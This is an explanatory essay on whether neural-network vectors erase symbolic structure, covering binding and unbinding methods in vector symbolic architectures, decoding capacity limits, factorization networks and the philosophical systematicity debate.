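# Whether high-dimensional vectors lose the meaning of what they represent, and how neuro-symbolic models try to keep it readable

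## What it could mean for a vector to lose its meaning

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day chatbots and image generators, turn each word or picture they receive into vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, then add, multiply and project these vectors, layer after layer, to produce an answer. Older artificial intelligence programs worked on symbols, which are discrete, reusable units, such as words or logical terms, that each stand for something and combine by explicit rules. A person can open such a program and read what it holds, but can't read the meaning of a list of decimals in the same way. Since the late 1980s, researchers have argued over whether the arithmetic inside a network destroys symbols or keeps them in a form that needs decoding.

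The argument matters in practice to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols or rules. Symbolic systems represent information explicitly, in terms a human can in principle understand, and *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists this as a basic difference between the symbolic and neural traditions. If vectors lose the meaning of the symbols, a system that passes its symbols through a neural network loses that advantage.

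### One number per item, or many

The simplest way to encode the words in "cats chase dogs" as vectors is to reserve one position for each word, so that "cats" becomes (1, 0, 0), "chase" becomes (0, 1, 0) and "dogs" becomes (0, 0, 1). Each number in this code, known as a localist or one-hot code, is easy to interpret because it corresponds to one word. But a vocabulary of fifty thousand words needs fifty thousand positions, and the vector for "cats" is as different from the one for "dogs" as it is from the one for "chase".

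A distributed code spreads each item over many numbers and uses each number to represent many items. A single number therefore can't be interpreted without the others, as Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*. Sharing numbers lets the code represent more items. Ten on-off positions can represent 120 items if each item switches on a different set of three, but only three items if no two can share a position. Similar things can also get similar vectors, which is much of the reason networks can apply what they learn about horses to donkeys.

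Ferrone and Zanzotto (2020), in *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the loss with a toy code that describes a word by its number of vowels, consonants and other characters. "Mouse" becomes (3, 2, 0) and "cat" becomes (1, 2, 0), so "mouse" is closer to "cat" than to "a". But "eats" and "some" both become (2, 2, 0). The code also fails on the sentence about cats and dogs, because "cats" and "dogs" both become (1, 3, 0) and no decoder can tell from that vector which word went in. Real networks learn their codes from data and use far more numbers, so whether they have such collisions must be checked case by case.

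A reader can see that "dogs" comes last in "cats chase dogs" and find the same word at the start of "dogs chase cats". In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder called this concatenative composition, in which the whole contains its parts unchanged. Functional composition is looser and requires only a reliable procedure for producing the whole from its parts. Vectors generally have only functional composition. Reusable parts go with the ability, which people take for granted, to understand a sentence when its words are rearranged. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues remark in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), it would be odd to meet someone who understood "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous 1988 attack on neural networks on this point.

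Adding word vectors together loses the order of the words. With one-hot vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (1, 1, 1), which shows which words are present but not who chases whom. Averaging learned vectors also loses word order. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) averaged the word vectors of each sentence and trained classifiers to answer simple questions from the result. The classifiers did no better than chance at spotting sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. They did well at identifying the tense of the main verb, but only because it matched the tense of most verbs in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences, so the average was enough.

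The standard remedy is to record each word together with its place. The word is the filler ("cats"), the place is the role (subject), and each has its own vector. Binding combines a filler vector with a role vector into a vector for the pair, "cats as subject". Bundling, which many authors call superposition, adds several vectors into one that represents them all. Binding before bundling gives the two sentences different vectors, because "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have different vectors. Unbinding takes the bundle and the role "subject" and recovers the filler, usually with some noise from the other pairs in the bundle. A cleanup step therefore compares the result with a codebook, the list of known vectors with their names, and picks the nearest entry. Decoding is the whole process of turning a vector into something a person can read.

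Kleyko and colleagues survey a family of methods built from these steps, called vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing. Their codebooks often consist of random vectors, which are hard to confuse because two random vectors with thousands of numbers each are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. The methods differ mostly in how they bind. The tensor product representation multiplies every number of the filler by every number of the role. Other methods multiply position by position, or shuffle the numbers in a fixed way. In Quanta Magazine (2023), Pentti Kanerva, a founder of the field, recommended shuffling for things that happen one after another. The algebra of each kind of binding determines how exactly it can be undone.

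### Who holds that vectors erase meaning

The case for erasure rests on the idea that a symbol is useful because it stays the same wherever it appears. A network turns a word into a list of decimals, multiplies the list by a matrix, passes it through a non-linear function and mixes it with the lists for other words. If the sentence was about dogs being chased, no part of the result stands for "dogs" or marks them as the ones being chased. An engineer who already knows what the vectors stood for may be able to reconstruct the sentence, but that knowledge comes from outside the network. The network itself has only numbers that lead to other numbers, so on this view the system has lost the sentence's structure.

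Descriptions of this view are easier to find than defences of it. Ferrone and Zanzotto disagree with it, arguing in their survey that vector representations approximate symbols and that the link between the two is strict. They open the survey with discrete symbols "fading away, erased by vectors or tensors", which sounds like an endorsement, but they write only that recent advances *seem* to show this.

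People who say that vectors lose meaning tend to claim a narrower loss. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, come closest to the full claim. They consider knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled relations between named things, and hold that turning a graph into vectors is a "lossy compression of the full semantics" that preserves the relations poorly. On a scale of low, medium and high, they therefore judge such systems to be medium at abstraction and planning and low at giving explanations that ordinary users can follow. The one measurement they cite is expert satisfaction, which was 70% for a mental-health assistant that maps raw data to named concepts and 47% for language models that call on outside tools. This compares whole systems, so it cannot show that vectors caused the difference.

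*Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) makes the weaker claim that vector forms of these graphs become incomprehensible to humans at scale. This claim is about readers, and it would hold even if the vectors preserved every relation. In *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, Karlgren and Kanerva (2021) limit their warning to averaging, which they call a lossy compression of the underlying observations. Averaging "coffee", "cocoa" and "tea" may give a serviceable point for hot drinks, but averaging drinks, cups, buns and the act of drinking does not give the Swedish notion of *fika*. The computer scientist Ray Mooney's complaint is about capacity. He quipped that nobody can cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector, a line Conneau and colleagues borrowed for their title.

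### The reply that a decoder is enough

*Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (Ferrone and Zanzotto, 2017), an earlier version of the survey, states the opposite view most plainly. It defines a representation as interpretable if it can be decoded. A representation is "human-interpretable" if each of its numbers has a specific meaning, and "decodable" if it looks obscure but a procedure can turn it back into symbols. Both count as interpretable, to different degrees. The 2020 version instead considers how far the encoding can be inverted and how closely the composition resembles concatenation, but it still treats a code as interpretable at the level of single symbols if a decoding function exists.

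In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) number the letters A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 and write the pair CA as (3, 1), which anyone can read. Suppose a network instead stores twice the first number plus the second, followed by the first minus the second. CA becomes (7, 2), which nobody would recognise, but simple algebra recovers the 3 and the 1. McCoy and colleagues make the general point that rotating and stretching a vector space hides its structure from people but leaves it intact for a network, which can easily undo such changes. If the network stored only the sum of the two numbers, CA, AC and BB would all be stored as 4, and no algebra could separate them.

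The reply seems plainly right that a vector can be illegible without its meaning having been erased, but it proves less than it appears to about everything else. According to *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), if inputs and vectors match one to one, then whatever can be extracted from the input text can also be extracted from the vector. Being able to decode information from a vector therefore doesn't show that the model uses it, just as a postman can carry an encrypted letter without using what it says.

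### Three things to lose

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "lose", which covers at least three different losses.

One is the loss of recoverability, when nobody can compute the original parts back from the vector. The sum (1, 1, 1), for example, preserves the words but not their order. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in large language models of the standard design, two different prompts produce different vectors with probability one, provided that training starts from random values and the network's functions are smooth. Many people had assumed otherwise, because several of the models' internal steps can map different inputs to the same output. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. The paper's algorithm recovers the exact text from left to right by trying candidate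 words at each position until the resulting vector matches the observed one. It needs the vectors for all positions; recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work. The guarantee also does not cover rounding the numbers, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The algorithm recovers only a string of words, so a reader of English must still work out who is chasing whom.

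A separate question is whether the system makes causal use of the parts that a decoder finds, so that its own behaviour depends on them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about which inks the printing works had in stock. Someone who walks across town with the map uses only the information about the streets. For Yetman, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so supports behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The behaviour need not succeed, since a walker who holds the map upside down gets reliably lost but is still using it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly holds that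 a system can have states that correlate closely with something in its surroundings without any of them working as a representation of it. To test for causal use in the running example, someone could alter just the part of the network's vector that seems to mark the subject of "cats chase dogs" and see whether the network changes its answer about who ran away.

Finally, a vector can lose its assigned meaning, which is whatever makes it stand for one thing in the world and not another. If somebody swaps the names "cats" and "dogs" in a codebook, every addition, multiplication and unbinding still works, but a vector that used to decode to "cats chase dogs" now decodes to "dogs chase cats". Nothing in the arithmetic determines which reading is right. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) notes that a vector has no particular meaning by itself. In these architectures, the designer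 assigns meanings to the initial vectors, and the meanings of the rest follow from the operations. In a network trained on text, nobody has made these assignments.

Written symbols have the same problem. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared symbolic programs to a learner trying to pick up Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each string of shapes leads only to more strings. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, extend the worry to language models, which seem caught in a "carousel of numbers". They argue that some models nevertheless have the right causal and historical relations to the world for their vectors to be about things in it, particularly after training on human feedback. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the kind of grounding at issue is a direct connection to things in the world, but maintains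 that the problem remains unsolved. Whoever is right, the shapes of symbols never linked them to the world, so turning symbols into vectors cannot have removed such a link.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

These losses are connected, but only in one direction. If two sentences produce exactly the same vector, no later step that receives only that vector can treat them differently, so a proof that the difference can't be recovered also proves that it can't be used. A difference that can be recovered may still go unused, and a system can recover and use the parts of a representation without error even when those parts stand for the wrong things.

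We can work out mathematically which operations destroy information and which can be undone by an exact or approximate inverse. Decoding studies test whether information can be recovered from systems that nobody designed to be readable, often by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read some property from a network's internal vectors. Testing whether a system uses that information requires replacing a vector with a reconstruction, or editing one part of it, and checking whether behaviour changes as it should if the vector has its supposed meaning. Experiments with people can provide evidence about use in human minds, since a way of binding that hid what two things have in common should also make people miss the similarity. Whether parts that exist only after decoding count as parts at all is a philosophical question.

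Checking that a vector has its assigned meaning requires comparing it with something outside the vectors. A purpose-built neuro-symbolic model can fix its codebook in advance, so the meanings are known as long as the rest of the system uses the vectors as assigned. If a model learns its symbols, someone has to check them against the things they are supposed to name, because the model can give correct answers even when its symbols are wrong. It can satisfy every rule while using its "cat" symbol for dogs and its "dog" symbol for cats, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

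## Mathematical analysis: which vector operations can be undone

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a vector by a matrix, a rectangular table of fixed numbers. This step is called a linear map. If a matrix M gives two different inputs, x and y, the same output, then Mx = My, so M(x − y) = 0. A linear map can therefore give two inputs the same output only when it sends their difference to zero. If no two inputs that can occur differ by such a vector, anyone who knows M can work out the input from the output.

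The letter codes in the previous section illustrate both outcomes. The pairs CA and BB, or (3, 1) and (2, 2), differ by (1, −1). The code that stores only the sum of the two numbers maps this difference to 0, so both pairs get the same code. The code that turned CA into (7, 2) maps the difference to (1, 2). It maps only (0, 0) to (0, 0), so it is invertible. An invertible map destroys no structure, though it can make structure hard for a human reader to see.

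A map can also greatly reduce the number of dimensions without merging any of the inputs it actually receives. The first step of a language model might use a matrix to turn a one-hot vector with 50,000 positions into 500 numbers. This matrix sends a space of at least 49,500 dimensions to zero, but its only inputs are the 50,000 one-hot vectors. Each of these picks out its own column of the matrix, so two words merge only if their columns are identical.

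Networks also apply nonlinear functions, and some of these merge inputs. The rectifier, a common one, replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −5 both become 0. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts give different vectors assumes smooth functions, so it does not cover networks that use the rectifier.

Some operations can be undone in theory but not reliably in practice. If an invertible matrix multiplies the difference between two vectors by 0.001, its inverse restores the difference by multiplying it by 1,000. But the inverse also multiplies any rounding error or noise along that direction by 1,000. A system that keeps only two decimals after the first multiplication loses the difference, so the inverse can't restore it.

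### Exact recovery with tensor products

Adding the vectors for two words fails the test because swapping the words changes the input but not the sum. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general fix. He began the work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of neural networks, and he wanted to store structures such as sentences and trees so that every number could help represent every constituent.

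Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR) binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The resulting table of products is called the outer product. TPR represents a whole structure by adding the tables for all its filler-role pairs.

Take two fillers, a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), and two roles, r1 = (1, 0) and r2 = (1, 1). Writing a table as a list of its rows, the outer product of a and r1 is [[1, 0], [2, 0]], and that of b and r2 is [[3, 3], [1, 1]]. Their sum is

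T = [[4, 3], [3, 1]].

The second column, (3, 1), is b, but a does not appear anywhere in the table. Multiplying T by the vector (1, −1) recovers a. This subtracts the second number in each row from the first, giving (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2). Multiplying T by (0, 1) returns the second column, which is b.

If a and b swap places, the table becomes [[4, 1], [3, 2]], and the same two multiplications return b and then a. The plain sum of the two fillers is (4, 3) in both cases. This sum is the first column of both tables because both role vectors begin with 1. The second column depends on which filler is paired with which role.

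The dot product of two vectors multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. The vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) work because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with r1 and 0 with r2, while (0, 1) has a dot product of 0 with r1 and 1 with r2. In general, multiplying T by an unbinding vector u gives a × (r1 · u) + b × (r2 · u). If u has a dot product of 1 with one role and 0 with all the others, the result is that role's filler. Such vectors exist for every role exactly when the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others.

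The most readable arrangement, [[1, 3], [2, 1]], gives each filler its own column. This is itself a TPR, with the one-hot roles (1, 0) and (0, 1). Smolensky points to NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. It used a version of this layout, giving each of seven neighbouring letters its own group of input units. Multiplying the table by [[1, 0], [1, 1]], whose rows are r1 and r2, produces T. Any TPR with linearly independent roles can be made this way, by starting with one column per filler and applying a linear map that loses no information.

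Unbinding requires the roles but no list of possible fillers, so (1, −1) would recover a exactly even if a represented a previously unseen word. However, a reader who assumed the wrong roles would get a wrong answer with no sign of the error. For example, decoding T with one-hot roles gives the fillers (4, 3) and (3, 1).

The length of the role vectors limits this method. In the worked case they have two numbers, so only two roles can be independent. If we add a third, r3 = (0, 1), then r2 = r1 + r3, and a structure with "cats" in both the first and third roles gives exactly the same table as one with "cats" in the second role alone, so no decoder can tell them apart. Smolensky says the representation saturates gracefully when a structure becomes too large for the network, and claims complete accuracy only below that point.

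Roles that are independent but nearly parallel cause the middle case described above. For example, if r1 = (1, 0) and r2 = (1, 0.01), the unbinding vectors are (1, −100) and (0, 100). An error of 0.01 in the second column of the table then becomes an error of 1 in the recovered filler.

Size is the more serious practical problem. Fillers of 100 numbers and roles of 10 need a table of 1,000 numbers. If that structure fills a role in a larger one, as a clause does inside a sentence, the result needs 10,000 numbers, and a third level needs 100,000. The algebra refutes the general claim that adding and multiplying vectors must erase structure, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use anything like this scheme.

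### Squeezing a pair into one vector

Several methods avoid the growth by making the bound pair the same size as each of its parts. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, use circular convolution, which in effect adds up the wrapped diagonals of the tensor product. For vectors of three numbers, the first number of the result is a1b1 + a2b3 + a3b2, and the other two are similar sums. Each of the nine products in the tensor product appears in exactly one of the three sums.

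This extra step is a linear map from n² numbers to n, and it sends a large space of differences to zero. As with the one-hot vectors, this is harmless if the structures people want to store rarely differ by a vector in that space. Choosing the filler and role vectors at random makes such differences unlikely.

To unbind, Plate convolved the result with a copy of the role in which all the numbers after the first are in reverse order. Convolving a random role with this copy gives a vector close to (1, 0, 0, ...). Convolving a filler with exactly (1, 0, 0, ...) would leave it unchanged, but because the vector is only close to this, the recovered filler has some noise even when the vector holds a single pair. An exact inverse usually exists, but it divides by the strength of each frequency in the role vector, so it amplifies any noise from other sources at frequencies where the role is weak.

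Multiply-add-permute, which Ross Gayler developed, is simpler. Its vectors consist of random +1s and −1s, and binding multiplies two of them position by position. Binding the filler (1, 1, −1, −1) to the role (1, −1, −1, 1) gives (1, −1, 1, −1). For a single pair with a known role, multiplying by the role again returns the filler exactly, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1.

The noise comes from bundling. Let S, V and O be the vectors for subject, verb and object, and write ⊙ for multiplication position by position. The vector for "cats chase dogs" is

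S⊙cats + V⊙chase + O⊙dogs.

Multiplying by S to find the subject gives cats + S⊙V⊙chase + S⊙O⊙dogs. The first term, cats, is the answer. The other two are products of unrelated random vectors, so they look like random vectors and match nothing in the codebook.

Cleanup replaces a noisy vector with the most similar vector in the codebook. One measure of similarity multiplies two vectors position by position and averages the results, which gives 1 for identical vectors and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 10,000 positions, the similarity of two unrelated vectors typically differs from 0 by about 0.01 (1/√10,000). The unbound vector above scores close to 1 against "cats" and rarely more than 0.05 against anything else in the codebook. Replacing it with the stored vector for "cats" removes the noise completely, so errors don't build up from one step to the next, but when cleanup fails, it returns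 the noise-free vector for the wrong word.

Cleanup also limits the method to the words on its list, because it replaces any unlisted word with the nearest listed one. A TPR, however, can return a new filler.

Multiply-add-permute also loses the role when a vector is bound to it twice. Because every vector is its own inverse, binding "cats" to the subject role twice, as the subject of a clause that is itself a subject, gives back plain "cats". The usual fix is to shuffle the vector's entries in a fixed order, once for each level or place. Shuffling only moves numbers around, so running it backwards undoes it exactly, and repeating it gives a new arrangement each time until the original order returns.

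### How many items fit in a bundle

Karlgren and Kanerva warn that human geometric intuition works well in three dimensions but fails in thousands, and that spatial pictures of meaning mislead because they are so simple. Only about 17% of random pairs of directions in three dimensions come within ten degrees of a right angle, while in 10,000 dimensions practically all of them come within two degrees. A flat plot of such vectors is a linear map that sends 9,998 dimensions to zero, so two points that touch on the plot may be far apart in the original space. A similarity of 0.08 would mean almost nothing in three dimensions, but in 10,000 it is eight times the chance level of 0.01.

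These small similarities determine how much a bundle can hold. Suppose someone adds K random vectors of +1s and −1s, each with 10,000 positions, and keeps only the sign of each total to save memory. If K is odd, each position in the result is a majority vote. A member's vote decides the outcome only when the other K − 1 votes tie, and otherwise the outcome is independent of that vote. The expected similarity between the bundle and any member is therefore the probability of such a tie.

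For three items, the other two votes tie half the time, so the similarity is 0.5, fifty times the chance noise. It falls to about 0.08 for 101 items and about 0.025 for 1,001 items. Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the similarity. Keeping the full totals instead of only their signs would slightly raise the similarity for 1,001 items, to about 0.032.

A similarity of 0.025 is two and a half times the typical chance value, but it can be too low for cleanup, which has to compare the right entry with every wrong one. Suppose the bundle holds 1,001 role-filler pairs, with each filler drawn from a codebook of 1,000. Unbinding one role gives a vector with a similarity of about 0.025 to the right filler. Its similarities to the 999 wrong fillers scatter around 0 with a typical size of 0.01, but the largest of them is usually about 0.032, so cleanup finds the right filler only about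 one time in four. With 101 pairs, the similarity to the right filler is 0.08, and cleanup makes an error about once in 100,000 tries. With 1,001 pairs but a codebook of just two fillers, cleanup would be right about 96% of the time, because there is only one wrong filler.

The information may still be in the vector despite this failure. Choosing 1,001 fillers, each from a list of 1,000, takes about 9,976 bits, and a vector of 10,000 signs can hold 10,000 bits, so this count doesn't rule out recovery by a better decoder. With 1,005 pairs, the total is about 10,016 bits, so some different lists of fillers must share a vector, and no decoder can tell those lists apart.

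*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) derives a different kind of limit, which applies when pairs are read out of Plate's vectors one at a time. If a vector of d numbers holds m pairs, the noise in each number of a retrieved filler has a variance of m/d, and the filler can carry at most (d/2) log₂(1 + 1/m) bits. Summed over all m pairs, the limit is 0.5 bits per number for one pair and 0.69 for ten, and it never exceeds about 0.72. Beyond a few pairs, adding more leaves the total nearly unchanged, so each filler can carry less information. A small codebook can lower the limit further, because picking one filler out of k conveys at most log₂ k bits.

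### Better decoders for the same vector

The limit of 0.72 bits treats all the other pairs in the bundle as noise, but the decoder can work out what they are and subtract them. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this helps by comparing ten decoding techniques, some from telecommunications and signal processing.

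They tried to recover a random sequence of symbols from a single vector of 500 numbers. They gave each symbol a random vector of +1s and −1s, shuffled the vector according to the symbol's place in the sequence, and added the shuffled vectors without reducing the totals to signs. The alphabets had 5, 15 or 100 symbols, and the sequences ran to 300 symbols, or 400 for the smallest alphabet. For each sequence length, they averaged the results over 20 random codebooks, with ten sequences per codebook.

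The simplest technique reverses the shuffle for one place and picks the nearest codebook entry, as in the cleanup described above. A refinement corrects for random vectors not being perfectly perpendicular. This helps with five symbols but hardly at all with 100.

"Explaining away" first decodes the entire sequence. Then, for each position, it subtracts the symbols it found at all the other positions and decodes what remains, repeating until the answers stop changing. This works well while most of the first guesses are right. When too many are wrong, it mostly subtracts symbols that were never there, which adds noise, and accuracy collapses. Matching pursuit, a more cautious version, accepts only the symbol decoded with the most confidence in each round, subtracts it, and decodes again.

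Another group of techniques treats the whole sequence as one large equation. Each combination of symbol and place is an unknown, and since only one symbol can occupy each place, nearly all the unknowns must be zero. Standard methods for finding solutions with few non-zero entries then decode every place at once. Combining these methods with matching pursuit gave the best results.

| Symbols in the alphabet | Best earlier rate, bits per number | Best rate in the comparison | Improvement |
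|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 17% |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 110% |

For the largest alphabet, the earlier decoders recovered the information in about 45 symbols from 500 numbers, while the best hybrid recovered the information in about 95. Each number can carry more than one bit because it is a sum that can take many values. The encoding was the same, so about half of what the hybrid recovered would have seemed lost to someone using the earlier decoders.

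To recover the extra information, the hybrids needed several orders of magnitude more computation than simple codebook decoding, and they have to decode the whole sequence even to retrieve one symbol. Their advantage also depends on sums with little noise or clipping. When Kleyko and colleagues added enough random noise, every technique did no better than guessing. As they reduced the noise, the simple technique was the first to beat chance with the smaller alphabets. They also tried clipping the totals to a narrow range to save memory. Explaining away did worse than the simple techniques it builds on, because subtraction assumes that the bundle is an exact sum. With the harshest clipping, to −1, 0 and 1, the simple techniques were the best choice.

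### Factoring a product of unknown vectors

Unbinding requires knowing the role, but sometimes every part is unknown. A system might represent a red circle in the top left of a picture as red⊙circle⊙top-left, and then need to recover the colour, shape and position from the product. Multiplying by "circle" and "top-left" would recover "red", but the system doesn't know those either. With 100 candidates each for colour, shape and position, there are a million combinations to check.

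In 2020, E. Paxon Frady and colleagues introduced the resonator network, which searches the combinations all at once. The project page *Resonator Networks* calls this "search in superposition" and gives two uses: finding an item in a tree and recognising numerals at different positions in a scene. The second use is possible because moving a shape amounts to binding it to a position.

The network keeps one estimate for each factor. Each estimate starts as the bundle of every vector in that factor's codebook, so the first colour estimate is a mixture of all the colours. To update it, the network multiplies the product by its current estimates for shape and position. If those estimates are correct, the result is exactly the vector for the correct colour. The network measures how similar the result is to each colour in the codebook, adds up the colour vectors weighted by those similarities, and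 keeps only the sign of each component of the sum as the new colour estimate. It then does the same for shape and position, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing.

At first, the bias towards the right answer is faint. With 100 candidates per factor, the initial mixtures for shape and position each have a similarity of about 0.08 to the correct vector, so the first result has an expected similarity of about 0.006 to the right colour. For vectors of 1,500 numbers, chance noise is about 0.026, four times as large. The method depends on feedback in which a slightly better colour estimate improves the estimates for shape and position, which then improve the colour estimate. Once all three are right, they normally stay right, because multiplying the product by any two of them gives the third exactly.

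In *On the Role of Noise in Factorizers for Disentangling Distributed Representations* (2024), Karunaratne, Hersche and colleagues at IBM measured the capacity of methods that separate a combined vector into its factors. They defined capacity as the largest number of possible combinations for which a method finds the right one at least 99% of the time, in fewer steps than checking them all. They ran 5,000 trials at each problem size. The basic resonator network reached about 10⁵ combinations for two factors with vectors of 1,000 numbers, 10⁶ for three factors with 1,500 numbers, and 10⁷ for four factors with 2,000 numbers.

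Beyond those sizes the network often falls into a limit cycle, in which the estimates repeat the same few states without reaching the answer. The update rule is deterministic, so running it longer doesn't help. The search fails even though the product still determines its factors, because random vectors this long almost never give two combinations the same product.

The IBM work uses noise to knock the network out of its cycles. One version computes with analogue memory devices whose natural variation disturbs every step. The other permanently flips some of the signs in the copy of the codebook that the network uses to rebuild its estimates, which takes few resources on ordinary digital hardware. Both also ignore weak similarities when rebuilding an estimate. Karunaratne and colleagues found that each version raised capacity at least fiftyfold. For two and three factors, neither had clearly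 reached its limit at the largest sizes they tried. For four factors, the version with fixed sign flips reached its limit somewhere above 5 × 10⁹ combinations, and the version with noise at every step could handle more.

### Factoring methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has either improved the search or changed the vectors so that less searching is needed. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues, 2026) improves the search with diffusion models, which many image generators use to turn noise into a plausible picture by gradually removing the noise. The method runs one diffusion process for each factor. Each process pulls its estimate towards the entries in that factor's codebook, while a shared correction pulls the product of the estimates towards the observed vector.

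With vectors of 1,000 numbers and 100 steps, their main version handled twice as many combinations as a resonator network, and another version handled 5.38 times as many when there were five factors. The main version also recovered more factors when one bundle held several objects. With three factors, 10⁴ combinations and noise equivalent to eight objects, the resonator network recovered 26% of the factors and the best diffusion version recovered 51%. Yeung and colleagues describe resonator networks as the state of the art, but they didn't test the noise-based versions, which had already shown much larger gains over the same baseline.

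Capacities are hard to compare across papers because the definitions differ. Yeung and colleagues require 95% of the factors to be right. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), which generates its random vectors with light, allows six attempts of up to 80 steps each and defines capacity as the size at which half the trials succeed.

Repeated attempts make sense because a wrong answer is easy to detect by multiplying the proposed factors together and comparing the result with the original product. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) uses this check when finding the arm position that reaches a target point. If the factors haven't settled after 50 steps, or their product isn't similar enough to the target, the program replaces some of the estimates with random vectors and tries again.

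Older methods store colour⊙shape. *FactorHD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed label to each factor before multiplying, so it stores (L1 + colour)⊙(L2 + shape). Multiplying this by L2 turns the second bracket into 1 plus noise, leaving L1 + colour plus noise. Ordinary cleanup can then recover the colour. Each factor takes one pass through its own codebook, so the work grows with the number of candidates per factor rather than the number of combinations.

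Zhou and colleagues report accuracy above 99% on single objects, and at 10⁹ combinations their method ran about 5,667 times faster than earlier ones. The method multiplies by labels, which serve much the same purpose as known roles. A plain product contains no such labels, so the method does not solve the original problem faster. Scenes with several objects also remain difficult. On picture puzzles with vectors of 1,000 numbers, accuracy was 100% for a single central object and 75.88% for objects in a three-by-three grid.

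All these methods are heuristics that usually work. In *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery*, Deng and Raviv (2025) obtained guarantees by replacing random codebooks with error-correcting codes, which are also used to recover data from scratched discs. In an earlier proposal, Raviv drew the vectors for each attribute from a separate part of a code, arranged so that each product can come from only one combination of attributes. Finding the factors of a noiseless product then means solving linear equations, much as in a TPR, without an iterative search. Splitting a noisy sum of several objects remained hard, and the 2025 paper solves that problem too.

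The vectors consist of N blocks of N numbers each. The decoder first works out from each block how many of the objects have each code symbol there. It then looks for a set of objects that matches all the counts, and it succeeds even if a limited number of blocks are wrong. This guarantee covers a limited number of different objects, though each may appear many times. The limit falls as the code allows more possible objects. For example, with N = 100 (10,000 numbers per vector) and up to ten damaged blocks, the limit is about 80 different objects if the code allows 10,000 possible objects, and about ten if it allows 10¹⁶.

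Deng and Raviv also show that, even without noise, nobody can raise the limit in general. In a small code with seven symbols, 0 to 6, and seven places, the limit is six different objects. One collection of seven contains the sequences that repeat a single symbol, 0000000, 1111111 and so on up to 6666666. Another contains the sequences that count upwards and wrap round, 0123456, 1234560 and so on up to 6012345. The two collections have no sequence in common, but in both, each symbol occurs exactly once at every place. Their vectors therefore add up to the same total, and no decoder can tell which collection went in.

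## Philosophical arguments: whether recoverable parts are real parts

Something can be computed from a representation without being part of it. Anyone can work out a person's age from a birth date, but the date doesn't contain the age. Likewise, the words in "cats chase dogs" might not be parts of the sentence's vector, even when unbinding recovers them exactly. Philosophers of mind took up this question in the late 1980s because a famous argument about human thought depended on it.

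### The argument from systematicity

People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that it is strong evidence for structured symbols in the mind. If a mind has reusable representations of John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, it can form either thought from them.

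The theory requires complex representations to consist of simpler ones and to take their meaning from those parts and their arrangement. It also requires mental processes to respond to that arrangement, so that one rule can handle every sentence of the same form. A system that meets both requirements has what Fodor called a language of thought, and the literature calls such systems "classical".

Connectionists, who model the mind as a neural network, then face a dilemma. A network without structured symbols can't explain why thought is systematic, but a network with them is only the hardware for a symbol system, much as transistors are the hardware for a spreadsheet, and adds nothing to the psychology of thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the level at which brain states represent the world. It is compatible with brains being networks of neurons, because such a network can run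 a symbol system at that level.

The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) reconstructs it as first showing that a network with one unit per concept can't be systematic, then adding that nothing changes if each concept is a pattern over many units. Those two cases cover every network, so the argument also rules out networks that run symbol programs, which everyone agrees are systematic. He compares exempting such networks to proving that no planet can support life and then exempting the Earth because we already know about it.

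Chalmers argues that the mistake is to assume that what holds for single units also holds for patterns. If each concept has its own unit, a network can represent a combination only by switching on several units at once, which loses word order. A pattern over many units can represent the same word differently in different positions, as binding does.

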